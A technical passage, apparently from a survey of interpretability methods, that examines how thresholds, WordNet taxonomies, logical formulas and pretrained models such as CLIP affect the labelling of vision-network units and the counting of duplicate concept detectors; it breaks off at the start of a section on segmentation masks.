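Here I is the mutual information between "the unit is on" and "the concept is present", which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio I/H is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

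Choosing a separate threshold for each concept can correct the labels of detectors for rare concepts. The hypothetical donkey detector in the previous section was labelled "horse" because its threshold turned it on for far more pixels than donkeys covered. A threshold chosen for donkeys could turn it on for the donkey pixels alone. That would raise its IoU for "donkey" from 0.03 to 1, and it would no longer be wrongly counted as a duplicate horse detector.

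Many duplicates nevertheless remained in the generators. In one layer of a network that generates images of dining rooms, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a network that generates images of living rooms, 65 of 512 matched sofas. Such specialised networks may well need many units for tables and sofas, but a badly chosen activation threshold is unlikely to explain these duplicates.

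*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate threshold for each concept in transformers, which process an image or text as a sequence of pieces called tokens. A token's score is how well its activations align with the concept's direction. Even in the best layers, only about 40 percent of a concept's tokens scored higher than 98 percent of the tokens outside it. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the "animal" and "person" directions both respond strongly to the dog, but only "animal" reaches extreme values. At a low threshold, the two would look like detectors of the same thing.

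Detection worked best when the threshold let through only the top 5 to 10 percent of a concept's own tokens. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, detection scored 0.83 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. The best alternative, asking the model directly whether the concept was present, scored 0.69.

Goldberg and colleagues explain this by the way transformers combine tokens. In their simplified model, an attention head reads a concept's direction and writes its result back along the same direction. The gap Δ between two tokens' scores then grows from one layer to the next:

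Δ_next = (1 + λγV) · Δ

The constants λ and γ measure how strongly the head writes and reads the concept, and V is an average variance of the scores, weighted by attention. If the attention-weighted scores have a long upper tail, gaps between high scores grow faster than other gaps, so the strongest responses separate from the noise. Choosing the threshold requires labelled examples. The threshold made little difference for sparse autoencoder features, probably because training already keeps most of their activations at zero.

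*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) sets the threshold for counting an image at a multiple of the neuron's median activation. As the multiple varied from 4 to 12, one measure of label quality in a ResNet-50 stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. This doesn't contradict the result for "brown", because the method applies the threshold to images already among those that activate the neuron most strongly.

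Other adaptive thresholds filter the labels rather than the activations. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled the neurons of four vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, which also gives each label a similarity score. Oikarinen and Weng had suggested discarding labels that score below 0.16. Because the scores depend on the images and the word list, Dorszewski and colleagues instead used each layer's mean score as the cutoff, which averaged between 0.17 and 0.21 across the models. This kept about 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer.

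A cut-off at the mean will usually keep a similar share of neurons in each layer, however good the layer's labels are, so the total number of detectors gives little information about the network. The number of different labels is more informative. Early layers had fewer than 100 and late layers about twice as many. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons had the label "green", while in late layers most labels occurred only once or twice. The cut-off did not remove this duplication, which Dorszewski and colleagues could see more clearly because the layers had similar numbers of detectors.

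Adaptive rules can also create duplicates. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) treats a unit as relevant to a concept if its selectivity exceeds 0.3. If no unit exceeds 0.3, the threshold drops to the 80th percentile, so about a fifth of the units pass. In a layer of 256 units, about 51 could count as relevant to a concept that none of them detects well. This rule suits the paper's purpose of measuring whether the units relevant to a concept belong to the same group, but it would be a poor way to count detectors.

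*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* avoids choosing an alignment cut-off by integrating both the total count and the unique count over every cut-off from 0 to 1. The first integral is the sum of all the detectors' IoU scores, and the second is the sum of the best score for each label. Suppose a layer has three "dog" detectors with scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and one "car" detector with a score of 0.15. The integrals are then 0.50 and 0.35. Weak duplicates add little to the first integral, whereas at a fixed cut-off of 0.04 each counts as much as the best detector.

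### How a duplicate can reduce false alarms

Strict thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real examples. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured the false alarms of 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier, using labels from a method called Concept Induction. They collected pictures from Google Images for each label and recorded how many target and non-target images activated the neuron. Their thresholds were 0, 20, 40 and 60 percent of the neuron's highest recorded activation. The results for "building" were:

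| Units that must be active | Target images, above 0 | Non-target images, above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| 0 and 63 | 80.2% | 43.4% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

Of the images without a building, 72.3 percent activate unit 0 at least slightly. Raising the threshold to 60 percent reduces this to 2.3 percent, but the paper gives results for images with buildings only at the lowest threshold, so the number of buildings missed at 60 percent is unknown. Unit 63 also responds to buildings, and another of its labels is "edifice and skyscraper". Requiring both units to be active at the lowest threshold cuts false alarms to 43.4 percent, but also lowers the share of building images detected by about nine percentage points.

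The improvement depends on differences between the units, as it does with Fong and Vedaldi's weighted combinations. The figures for "skyscraper" give a rough idea of how large these differences are. At the lowest threshold, unit 22 has false alarms on 54.9 percent of non-target images and unit 63 on 51.6 percent. If the units were exact copies, their rates would be equal, and their false alarms would occur together at that same rate. If their false alarms were independent, they would occur together on about 28 percent of the images. The measured figure is 36.4 percent, which is closer to independence. The comparison is only approximate because the figures probably come from different sets of images. Some pairs detect more skyscrapers than one of their members does alone, which would be impossible on a single set.

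Requiring four units to activate together lowers the false-alarm rate for "skyscraper" to 13.1 percent while still catching 80.6 percent of the skyscrapers. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) also reports a high false-alarm rate for a "snowy mountain" neuron, which activates for 95 percent of target images and 52.6 percent of other images.

Dalal and colleagues mistakenly treat the false-alarm rate as the chance that a detection is wrong. That chance also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a building. At the lowest threshold, unit 0 would be active for 89 of them and for about 651 of the other photographs, so 88 percent of its detections would be wrong. Using the pair would lower this to 83 percent. Neither unit 0 alone nor the pair is a reliable building detector at this threshold.

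The rates also depend on which images are tested. The team repeated the test on 1,050 images from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, after crowd workers had added missing labels. At the lowest threshold, false alarms for the building pair fell from 43.4 to 11.5 percent, but at the 20 percent threshold, false alarms for "crosswalk" rose from 6.8 to 16.4 percent.

### Copies that no threshold can separate

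Adaptive thresholds remove redundancy from the description of a network, but not from the network itself. If two units always output the same value, any rule that computes thresholds from a unit's activations and the concept masks will give both units the same thresholds, and therefore the same masks and labels. The masks and labels will also match if one unit always outputs twice as much as the other, provided the rule uses quantiles, clusters, multiples of the median or percentages of the maximum, because all of these scale with the activations.

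If two units share a label at one threshold but get different labels at another, they were never copies. The first threshold hid a difference between them, as the loose one did for the painting and horse units. The number of unique detectors can rise from 40 to 50 this way without the network having learned ten more concepts.

Units that keep the same label at every threshold are more likely to be real duplicates, but two units labelled "dog" may still respond to different breeds or to dogs facing different ways. To find out whether one can replace the other, researchers have to compare their activations directly or change the network and measure the effect.

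## Getting more concepts out of existing labels

Changing a threshold changes how well a unit matches a mask, but every label still comes from the same list. Researchers can extend that list without outlining anything new by combining existing masks. They can use a taxonomy to merge the masks of related concepts, or search logical formulas such as "water AND NOT blue" for the one that best fits a unit.

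### Broader concepts from a taxonomy

Massidda and Bacciu expanded Broden's 672 object labels to 1,177 concepts by merging masks according to the WordNet taxonomy. The mask of each broader concept is the union of the masks below it. This is valid because a pixel that shows a cat, for example, also shows an animal.

The new masks are only as complete as the old ones. If nobody outlined the squirrels in the images, the "animal" mask leaves them out, and a unit that responds to squirrels gets a lower score for "animal" than it should.

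Some new concepts also have the same mask as another concept. Massidda and Bacciu illustrate their method with a taxonomy of six concepts: animal, carnivore, canine, feline, dog and cat. If only "dog" and "cat" have masks of their own, "canine" gets the same mask as "dog", "feline" the same as "cat", and "carnivore" the same as "animal". The six concepts then have only three different masks, so no measure of overlap can distinguish a cat detector from a feline detector. The 1,177 concepts presumably include some such pairs.

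Broader concepts often fit a unit better than narrow ones. Take an invented unit that is on for 50,000 pixels and responds to both cats and dogs:

| Concept | Pixels | Overlap with the unit | IoU | Share of the concept covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 30,000 | 15,000 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Animal (the union) | 70,000 | 35,000 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Concepts with merged masks make up at least 43 percent of the vocabulary. In AlexNet, they made up more than half of the concepts that passed the IoU cut-off, even when the cut-off was low, so they did somewhat better than concepts with original masks.

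The number of unique detectors may not rise by as much, because Massidda and Bacciu count every unit-concept pair that passes, so one unit can contribute "cat", "feline" and "animal" at once. Under the one-label rule, a taxonomy can even create duplicates. The unit in the table changes from a dog detector to an animal detector. If another unit responds to horses and cows, its label may also change from "horse" to "animal", and the two units would then share a label.

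### A score that ignores activity outside the concept

Massidda and Bacciu also propose a second score, to be used beside IoU:

σ_L(d, c) = Σ |L_c(x) ∩ M_d(x)| / Σ |L_c(x)|

This is the share of the concept's pixels where the direction d is on, known in statistics as recall. IoU falls when a unit is also on outside the concept, but recall does not, so a unit that responds to several concepts can score well on all of them. The two scores give very different labels for unit 196 in the last block of a ResNet-18:

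| Best by IoU | Score | Best by recall | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House | 0.098 | Bandstand | 0.631 |
| Shelter | 0.035 | Pavilion | 0.568 |
| Building | 0.031 | Shed | 0.469 |
| Roof | 0.025 | Greenhouse | 0.403 |
| Hovel | 0.021 | Circus tent | 0.401 |

Only "house" passes the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04. But the unit is on for just 0.5 percent of all pixels, so its recall of 0.631 for bandstands is about 126 times what an unrelated unit would get.

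Recall is biased towards rare and specific concepts. A unit that is active over 0.5 percent of the area cannot cover a fifth of any concept that fills more than 2.5 percent of it, so common concepts cannot score well. Merging concepts whose masks don't overlap doesn't help either, because the broader concept's recall is the average of the narrower concepts' recalls, weighted by area, and can't exceed the highest of them. This is why the last column of the cat and dog table shows 0.50 three times.

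This preference can correct some false duplicates. The invented donkey detector that IoU mislabelled as "horse" has a recall of 1 for donkeys and only 0.25 for horses. However, a unit can have high recall for a rare concept even if nearly all of its activity is in response to something else, so high recall is weak evidence that the unit specialises in that concept.

### Grouping detectors by meaning

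A count of labels treats "shirt" and "sweater" as no more alike than "shirt" and "castle". WordNet can supply the missing relation. Massidda and Bacciu use Jiang-Conrath similarity, which is high when the distance between two concepts is small:

distance(a, b) = IC(a) + IC(b) − 2 · IC(nearest shared ancestor)

IC stands for information content, the negative logarithm of how often a concept and its subtypes occur in a large body of text. Rare, specific concepts have a high IC. Shirts and sweaters share the fairly specific ancestor "garment", so the distance between them is small. Shirts and castles share only very general ancestors, so the distance is large.

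Two detectors are linked if the similarity between their concepts exceeds a threshold and one detector's unit comes before the other's in the network. Linked detectors form a group, which Massidda and Bacciu call a neural circuit. A low threshold merges all the detectors into a single group, while a high one leaves few links.

To test whether the groups matter to the network, they switched off 27 units in AlexNet, a group whose detectors matched six concepts: clothing, garment, trouser, sweater, shirt and jersey. They measured how much less often the correct scene was among the network's five best guesses. As a control, they switched off only the units for "jersey", the most common concept in the group. The table gives the five worst-affected scenes in each test, with the loss in percentage points.

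| Scene | All 27 units off | Only "jersey" units off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing store | 8 | 5 |
| Gift shop | 6 | 5 |
| Dressing room | 5 | – |
| Fabric store | 3 | 4 |
| Closet | 3 | – |
| Hardware store | – | 3 |
| Castle | – | 2 |

The scenes in the first test have more to do with clothes, which supports the grouping. The sizes of the losses are less convincing evidence. The "jersey" units are a subset of the 27, so the first test switches off more units and would probably do more damage whatever they detected. Switching off 27 units from an unrelated group would have been a better control. The test also cannot show whether the units duplicate one another. The "jersey" units alone account for five of the eight points lost on clothing stores, and the remaining units could be partial copies of them or contribute something different.

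A second test used directions learned from labelled images instead of single units. For six animal concepts in two successive layers of ResNet-18, Massidda and Bacciu took a small step along one concept's direction in the earlier layer. Among places that show a given concept, they measured the fraction where this step raised that concept's activation in the later layer. They subtracted one half from this fraction to get a weight, so a weight of 0 means no consistent influence. The weight from "vertebrate" to "placental", WordNet's entry for placental mammals, was 0.368, so the step raised the activation at about 87 percent of those places. Weights between related concepts were consistently positive, while weights between randomly chosen concepts averaged zero. This is better evidence that relations in WordNet correspond to something in the network's computation.

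*HINT* (2022) also uses WordNet to connect neurons with broader and narrower concepts, and identifies groups of neurons that contribute to the same concept. It found that networks trained only on narrow labels, such as "Husky" and "Persian cat", still develop neurons for the broader categories that contain them. Broader labels can therefore describe something the network has learned, even if they were in neither its training labels nor the original masks.

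### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows any logical combination of concepts, whereas a taxonomy permits only unions of related ones. AND keeps the pixels that two masks share, OR keeps those in either mask, and AND NOT removes the second mask's pixels from the first.

A formula can separate two units that share a label. Suppose water covers 120,000 pixels in a dataset, and half of those pixels are blue. Units A and B are each active on 50,000 pixels, 18,000 of which lie outside water. Unit A is active on 30,000 pixels of blue water and 2,000 of other water, while unit B is active on 2,000 pixels of blue water and 30,000 of other water.

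| Label | IoU with unit A | IoU with unit B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Water AND blue | 0.375 | 0.019 |
| Water AND NOT blue | 0.019 | 0.375 |

If each label is a single concept, both units are water detectors and one counts as a duplicate. Formulas give the two units different labels, each a much better fit.

Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using 1,105 labelled concepts. There are about 12 billion ways to write a formula with up to three of these concepts, though many are equivalent. They could not try them all, so they used beam search. The search first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then joins each of the ten to every concept with each connective, scores the results and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this until the formulas reach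 a maximum length.

The best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and one of ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula joins bullrings with baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit is therefore a general detector of sports grounds, and "bullring" was just the closest single label. Across the layer, the mean IoU rose 68 percent, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little more.

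Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination. One of these units detects water that isn't blue and contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks. So in this case the formula identified a difference that affects the output.

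La Rosa and colleagues extended this method by labelling separate ranges of activations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) builds formulas from masks that a model produces.

### How often the search misses the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula by discarding the partial formula it builds on. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives the example of a ResNet-18 unit for which beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045. The best formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. To find it, the search would have to keep "table OR chair" after the second step, but that formula probably scores badly because it also covers tables and chairs outside dining rooms.

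Their algorithm avoids this by calculating, for each unfinished formula, upper and lower limits on the IoU that its extensions could reach. If one formula's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the algorithm discards the first without testing its extensions. It treats pixels with exactly one label separately from pixels with several, because only pixels with several labels leave any uncertainty about how masks overlap. The upper limit is never too low and the lower limit is never too high, so the algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula among those that use each concept once and add one concept at a time. With Broden's labels, the search took about 96 minutes per ResNet-18 unit, roughly as long as a plain beam search.

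La Rosa and Gilpin could then check how often beam search had failed:

| Network | Units with a different formula | Mean IoU of those units, beam search | Mean IoU of those units, best formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

These figures are for formulas of up to three concepts and a search that kept five candidates. Mu and Andreas kept ten, so their search may have failed less often. The losses in IoU are small, but in most of the failures the two formulas named different concepts.

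In some cases, the two searches returned formulas that had the same IoU and differed only in arrangement. One beam-search formula was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so this can't be checked against the data. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers the same pixels without the untested exclusion.

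The small differences in IoU matter for counting duplicates. For another unit, "(house AND NOT garage) OR roof" scores 0.1633 and "(house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof" scores 0.1632. If two units were nearly identical, a trivial difference in their activations could give them different formulas. They would then count as two unique detectors, even if the search always found the best formula.

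### Separated units and overfitted formulas

Longer formulas make repeated labels disappear almost completely, as Mu and Andreas found in ResNet-18:

| Maximum number of concepts | Average number of units per label | Labels that only one unit has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.61 | 42% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 5 | 1.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |

When each label was a single concept, 15 units were labelled "pool table" and 12 were labelled "house". Dividing the 512 units by the average number of units per label gives about 196 different labels at length one and almost 500 at length three. The number of unique labels more than doubles without any new annotation or change to the network.

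Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the units are much more specialised than single labels suggest. They are clearly right about some units. Units 3 and 17, for example, share the single label "auditorium" but respond to different things. The ten-concept formula for unit 3 adds cinema screens, blackboards and lecture rooms, and excludes ceilings and floors. It raises the unit's IoU from 0.094 to 0.230, and the images that activate the unit most show screens. Unit 17 responds to flat areas, and its IoU rises only from 0.068 to 0.112.

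But most of the effect would probably occur even if many units were near copies. With billions of possible formulas and only 512 units, two units will rarely get exactly the same formula unless they are almost identical. In the same layer, three units have the label "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as two labels, but all five units seem to detect much the same thing. When labels are this specific, the number of unique detectors approaches the number of units and no longer measures duplication well. The result was similar in a text model, where 39 percent of the single labels belonged to only one neuron, compared with 86 percent at length three and all of them at length ten.

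Some of the added detail is overfitting, meaning that the formula describes chance features of the labelled images. Raising the limit on formula length should not lower the highest IoU found, because the search can still return shorter formulas. Unit 0 has an IoU of 0.075 for "reception" and 0.106 for "reception OR work surface OR bar". Seven further terms, including "AND NOT bottle" and "AND NOT drawer", raise it to 0.107. This small increase is not good evidence that the unit has learned to ignore bottles.

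Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object to judging formulas by the same score that the search maximises. They propose detection accuracy instead. Among the images that contain what the label describes, this is the share in which the unit's mask overlaps it at least once. Three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single labels for more than 99 percent of the units in all four networks they tested, but the single label had the higher detection accuracy for 54 to 56 percent of the units in three networks and for 38 percent in AlexNet. Detection accuracy also generally fell as formulas got longer.

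This shows that a higher IoU is not enough to make a longer formula better, but detection accuracy is also biased. Adding a concept with OR usually lowers detection accuracy if the unit detects that concept less consistently than the others, even when the broader description is correct. The measure also doesn't count false alarms. It seems more useful for deciding when to stop the search than for choosing the formula. When Makinwa and colleagues let the search continue only while detection accuracy improved, 245 of ResNet-18's 512 units kept a single concept and the others got formulas of various lengths. When they also used it to choose the formula, 438 units got a single concept, and the scores became less closely related to the network's accuracy.

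A more direct test for overfitting is to search for a formula on some of the images and score it on the others, as Fong and Vedaldi did with their weighted combinations of units. To test whether two formulas separate two units, one could also score each formula on the other's unit. In the water example, "water AND blue" scores 0.375 for its own unit and 0.019 for the other. If both formulas score about the same for both units on new images, the units should still count as duplicates.

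### What combining labels cannot add

However long a formula is, it can only use distinctions that are already in the labels. To see why, list the labels of a single pixel p as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry for each of the V concepts:

s(p) = (L_1(p), L_2(p), …, L_V(p))

A single concept depends on one entry of this row. AND, OR and NOT combine values at the same pixel, so their result also depends only on the row. By repeating this argument for each step in building a formula F, one finds that every formula is a function of s(p) alone. Therefore:

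if s(p) = s(q), then F(p) = F(q)

Two pixels with the same set of labels are either both in the formula's mask or both outside it. The same holds for a mask built through WordNet, because a taxonomic union joins labels with OR.

Suppose that a dataset contains rocking chairs and folding chairs, both labelled only "chair". Each kind covers 40,000 pixels. One unit responds only to rocking chairs and another only to folding chairs. Each is on for 50,000 pixels, of which 30,000 are on its own kind of chair and 20,000 on areas without labels. Both have the same IoU for "chair":

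IoU(chair) = 30,000 / (50,000 + 80,000 − 30,000) = 0.30

If someone had outlined the rocking chairs separately, the first unit would score 30,000 / (50,000 + 40,000 − 30,000) = 0.50 for them, and the second would score 0. No formula can produce a mask of the rocking chairs from the existing labels, because it would have to include some pixels labelled "chair" and exclude others with the same label. The two units therefore still count as duplicates, although they never respond to the same chair. The water units could be told apart only because somebody had labelled the colour blue.

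WordNet lists rocking chairs as a kind of chair, which makes it possible to build a chair mask from a rocking-chair mask. It doesn't help to build a rocking-chair mask from a chair mask, because that requires knowing which of the chair pixels show rocking chairs, and WordNet has no information about the images.

Other labels can sometimes substitute for a missing one. If most of the rocking chairs stand on porches and the images have scene labels, "chair AND porch" will separate the two units fairly well, because the porch labels give the pixels different rows. The formula still misses rocking chairs indoors and includes folding chairs on porches. Mu and Andreas found a real example in a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The unit seems to detect vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label, and the formula approximates them with three objects that have such rails.

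The limit is on which pixels can be told apart, and it hardly restricts the number of labels. If the pixels in the images carry K different non-empty sets of labels, formulas of unlimited length can produce 2^K different masks, because each formula can include or leave out any set. With only 20 sets, that is more than a million masks. The vocabulary ceiling from the first section therefore no longer matters, and the number of units becomes the effective limit on the count. But every mask is made from the same K groups of pixels, and no formula can separate pixels that have the same labels.

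Adding spatial relations such as "above" and "below", a possibility Mu and Andreas mention, would weaken the limit somewhat. A formula such as "chair below window" also depends on the labels of other pixels, so it could separate two chairs with identical labels if their surroundings were labelled differently. It would still give the same result for a rocking chair and a folding chair in the same position under the same window.

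## Letting pretrained models supply the labels

No combination of existing labels can distinguish a rocking chair from a folding chair if both are labelled only "chair". Distinguishing them requires more information about the images. A large pretrained model can supply it without more work by annotators, because it has already learned from captions or masks what a great many named things look like. Some methods use such a model to choose or write a label for each unit, while others use it to draw the masks.

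### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

CLIP, the model that Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect uses, turns images and texts into vectors. Its training moved the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so the inner product of an image's vector and a text's vector measures how well the text fits the image.

CLIP-Dissect starts from N unlabelled images and a list of M words. It first computes a table P with one row per image and one column per word:

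P_ij = I_i · T_j

Here I_i is the vector of image i and T_j is the vector of word j. The method then runs the same images through the network under study and averages each unit's activation map, which gives every unit a list of N activations. It compares this list with each column of P and labels the unit with the word whose column matches best.

The matching rule makes a large difference. With plain cosine similarity, only 15.9 percent of a network's output units got the correct label, probably because the rule gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. The best rule, called SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most:

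score(t, k) = log p(t | B_k) − λ log p(t)

B_k is the set of images that show what unit k detects, and p(t | B_k) is the probability, computed from CLIP's scores, that word t fits all of them. Nobody knows exactly which images belong in B_k, so the rule gives the most activating image a 0.998 probability of belonging and the hundredth a 0.97 probability. p(t) is the average fit of word t over all units in the layer. Oikarinen and Weng set λ to 1.

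Subtracting that average changes how often labels repeat, so a count of unique labels from CLIP-Dissect isn't directly comparable with one from Network Dissection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "dog" fits a unit's images with probability 0.4 and "beagle" with probability 0.3, while the averages over the layer are 0.10 and 0.01. The ratios are 4 and 30, so the unit is labelled "beagle" although "dog" fits better. In a layer with many dog units, the rule favours specific words. This can reveal a real difference between two units, but it can also pick a word that is too narrow. For example, one unit that Network Dissection labels "car" is labelled "chevrolet" by CLIP-Dissect. Exact copies still share a label, because the penalty for a word is the same for every unit.

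CLIP-Dissect can name things that none of the images show. Using only images from CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds, it gave the correct breed to 46 of the 118 output units for dog breeds in a ResNet-50, and the correct species to 22 of the 59 for birds. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. IoU would be 0 in all these cases. CLIP gives every image some similarity to every word, and a pattern of faint resemblances can be enough to identify a unit. The label is then a prediction of a response that nobody has observed.

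The method has trouble with simple patterns such as textures, because averaging the activation map discards the position of the response. It also depends on how well CLIP handles the images, so Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail for a network that classifies astronomical images.

### Descriptions without a word list

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, a method that does not use the list. It first adds close-up crops of the most strongly activating regions to the probing images, which recovers some of the information about position. The captioning model BLIP then writes a caption for each of the images that activate the unit most strongly, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises what the captions have in common in five candidate descriptions.

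To choose among the candidates, the method generates ten new pictures for each with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images. It shows these to the network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit. A candidate's score combines this ranking with the similarity between its pictures and the unit's original images. The new pictures can help when captions alone are not enough to identify what activates a unit. For example, if every photograph that activates it shows a dog on grass, pictures of grass without dogs can show which of the two matters. In a test with human raters, this step raised the average rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, with no gain in the first of the four layers.

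Free descriptions remove the limit set by a fixed vocabulary, but they make unique detectors harder to count, since two descriptions of the same thing rarely use identical words. Bai and colleagues group units whose descriptions have CLIP text vectors with a similarity of at least 0.8, so their count of unique detectors depends on that cut-off.

They applied the method to a ResNet-50 that classifies satellite images into ten types of land. In its last block, 853 of the 2,048 units (41.65 percent) had the label "fishing". Removing all of them left the overall accuracy at 95.26 percent and didn't change the accuracy for any class. Another 29.74 percent of the units had the labels "pink" or "purple", and removing those cut the overall accuracy to 24.33 percent.

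The "fishing" units, the largest group of duplicates in the layer, may be inactive. The probing images included ordinary photographs from ImageNet as well as satellite images. If a unit never activates, all images tie at zero, and its "most activating" images may be whichever come first in the dataset. ImageNet's first class is the tench, a fish that people often photograph in an angler's hands. This is a guess, but it would explain both the label and why removing the units did no harm.

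Another experiment suggests that units with unique labels may not be the most valuable ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on aerial images, Bai and colleagues removed the units whose descriptions matched no other unit's, then retrained the classifier that uses the network's output. With 59 percent of the fourth layer removed, accuracy was 72.0 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for the full network and 70.0 percent after removing equally many units at random. The larger groups of units tended to have clear concepts, while units outside the groups often had vague or irrelevant descriptions, so a label may be unique just because it is bad. But the advantage over random removal is only about two points, and retraining the classifier hides some of the damage in both cases.

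### What tests of the labels measure

Hidden units have no official correct label, so Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output units, each of which corresponds to a named class. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as its word list, the method chose the right name for 95.0 percent of a ResNet-50's output units when it used ImageNet images, but only 46.2 percent when it used CIFAR-100 images. In a scene-recognition network, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58 percent of 267 output units correctly, compared with 44 percent for Network Dissection, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's annotations.

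The word list also affects how accurate the labels are. On a scale where 1 means that a label has the same meaning as the class name, the labels averaged 0.42 with Broden's list, 0.53 with 20,000 common English words and 0.97 with the class names themselves. The test becomes easy when the list contains a correct label for every unit, but it may contain none for a hidden unit. Oikarinen and Weng found that the descriptions were a good match for 65.5 percent of 500 randomly chosen units.

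Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare four labelling methods on 800 hidden units of a ResNet-50. For each unit, the workers saw the ten images that activated it most, rated every label from 1 to 5 and chose the best one. MILAN, one of the four methods, is a model trained to describe units using human descriptions of 20,000 other units.

| Method | Average rating | Chosen as best |
| --- | --- | --- |
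| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% |

The comparison somewhat favours Describe-and-Dissect, because its own procedure selected the images. Ten images also show only what activates a unit most strongly, so a label can describe them perfectly even if the unit responds just as often to something else.

The human descriptions of hidden units collected in MILANNOTATIONS do not provide a better standard. Bai and colleagues measured how similar each method's labels were to these descriptions, and giving every unit the same label, "depictions", scored higher than any of the methods. They attribute this to noise and disagreement among the annotators, which favours generic words. Since a completely redundant set of labels can score best, the test is no use for finding out how many different detectors a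 layer has.

### Concept Induction and images from the web

Concept Induction derives labels by logical inference instead of asking another neural network. As *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) describes, it gives each unit a positive set P, the images that activate it to at least 80 percent of its maximum, and a negative set N, those that reach at most 20 percent. A program called ECII then searches a hierarchy of about two million classes, taken from Wikipedia, for an expression E that fits the positive images and not the negative ones:

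coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

Z₁ contains the positive images that E describes, and Z₂ contains the negative images that E doesn't describe. The score ignores everything between 20 and 80 percent.

The hierarchy has far more classes than Broden, two million in all, but an image is linked to them only through the objects that people have listed for it. A photograph annotated with "door", for example, is linked to the class "door". ECII can combine such classes or move up to broader ones, but it can't identify an object that nobody listed. So the method needs people to list the objects in the images, though not to outline them.

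Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, value the method because people can follow the reasoning behind each label. They tried GPT-4 in place of ECII. People found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than ECII's, but preferred human-written explanations to both.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* labelled the 64 units of one late layer in an InceptionV3 network trained further on ten kinds of scene, then checked the labels on new images. For each label, it collected up to 100 pictures from Google Images and confirmed the label if at least 80 percent of the pictures set aside for this test activated the unit. Of the 64 labels, 32 passed. In a statistical test on the remaining pictures, 29 of these 32 units responded significantly more strongly to their own concept than to pictures of other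 concepts.

Half of the labels therefore failed on new images, which is a good reason not to trust labels matched only to the original images. Even confirmed units can have high false-alarm rates. The highest was for the "fence" unit, which was active for 77.85 percent of the pictures collected for other labels.

The 32 confirmed units have only 24 different labels. Six units are labelled "snowy mountain" and a seventh "snow, mountain". Snowy mountains were one of the ten scenes the network had to recognise, so it may well have learned several units for them. The annotations for these scenes probably also list few objects besides mountains, snow and sky, so ECII has little to distinguish the units by. A shortage of names can't be the cause, because there are two million classes. The six "snowy mountain" units are not exact copies, since their false-alarm rates on the web pictures range from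 40.8 to 68.3 percent.

### Masks from a segmentation model

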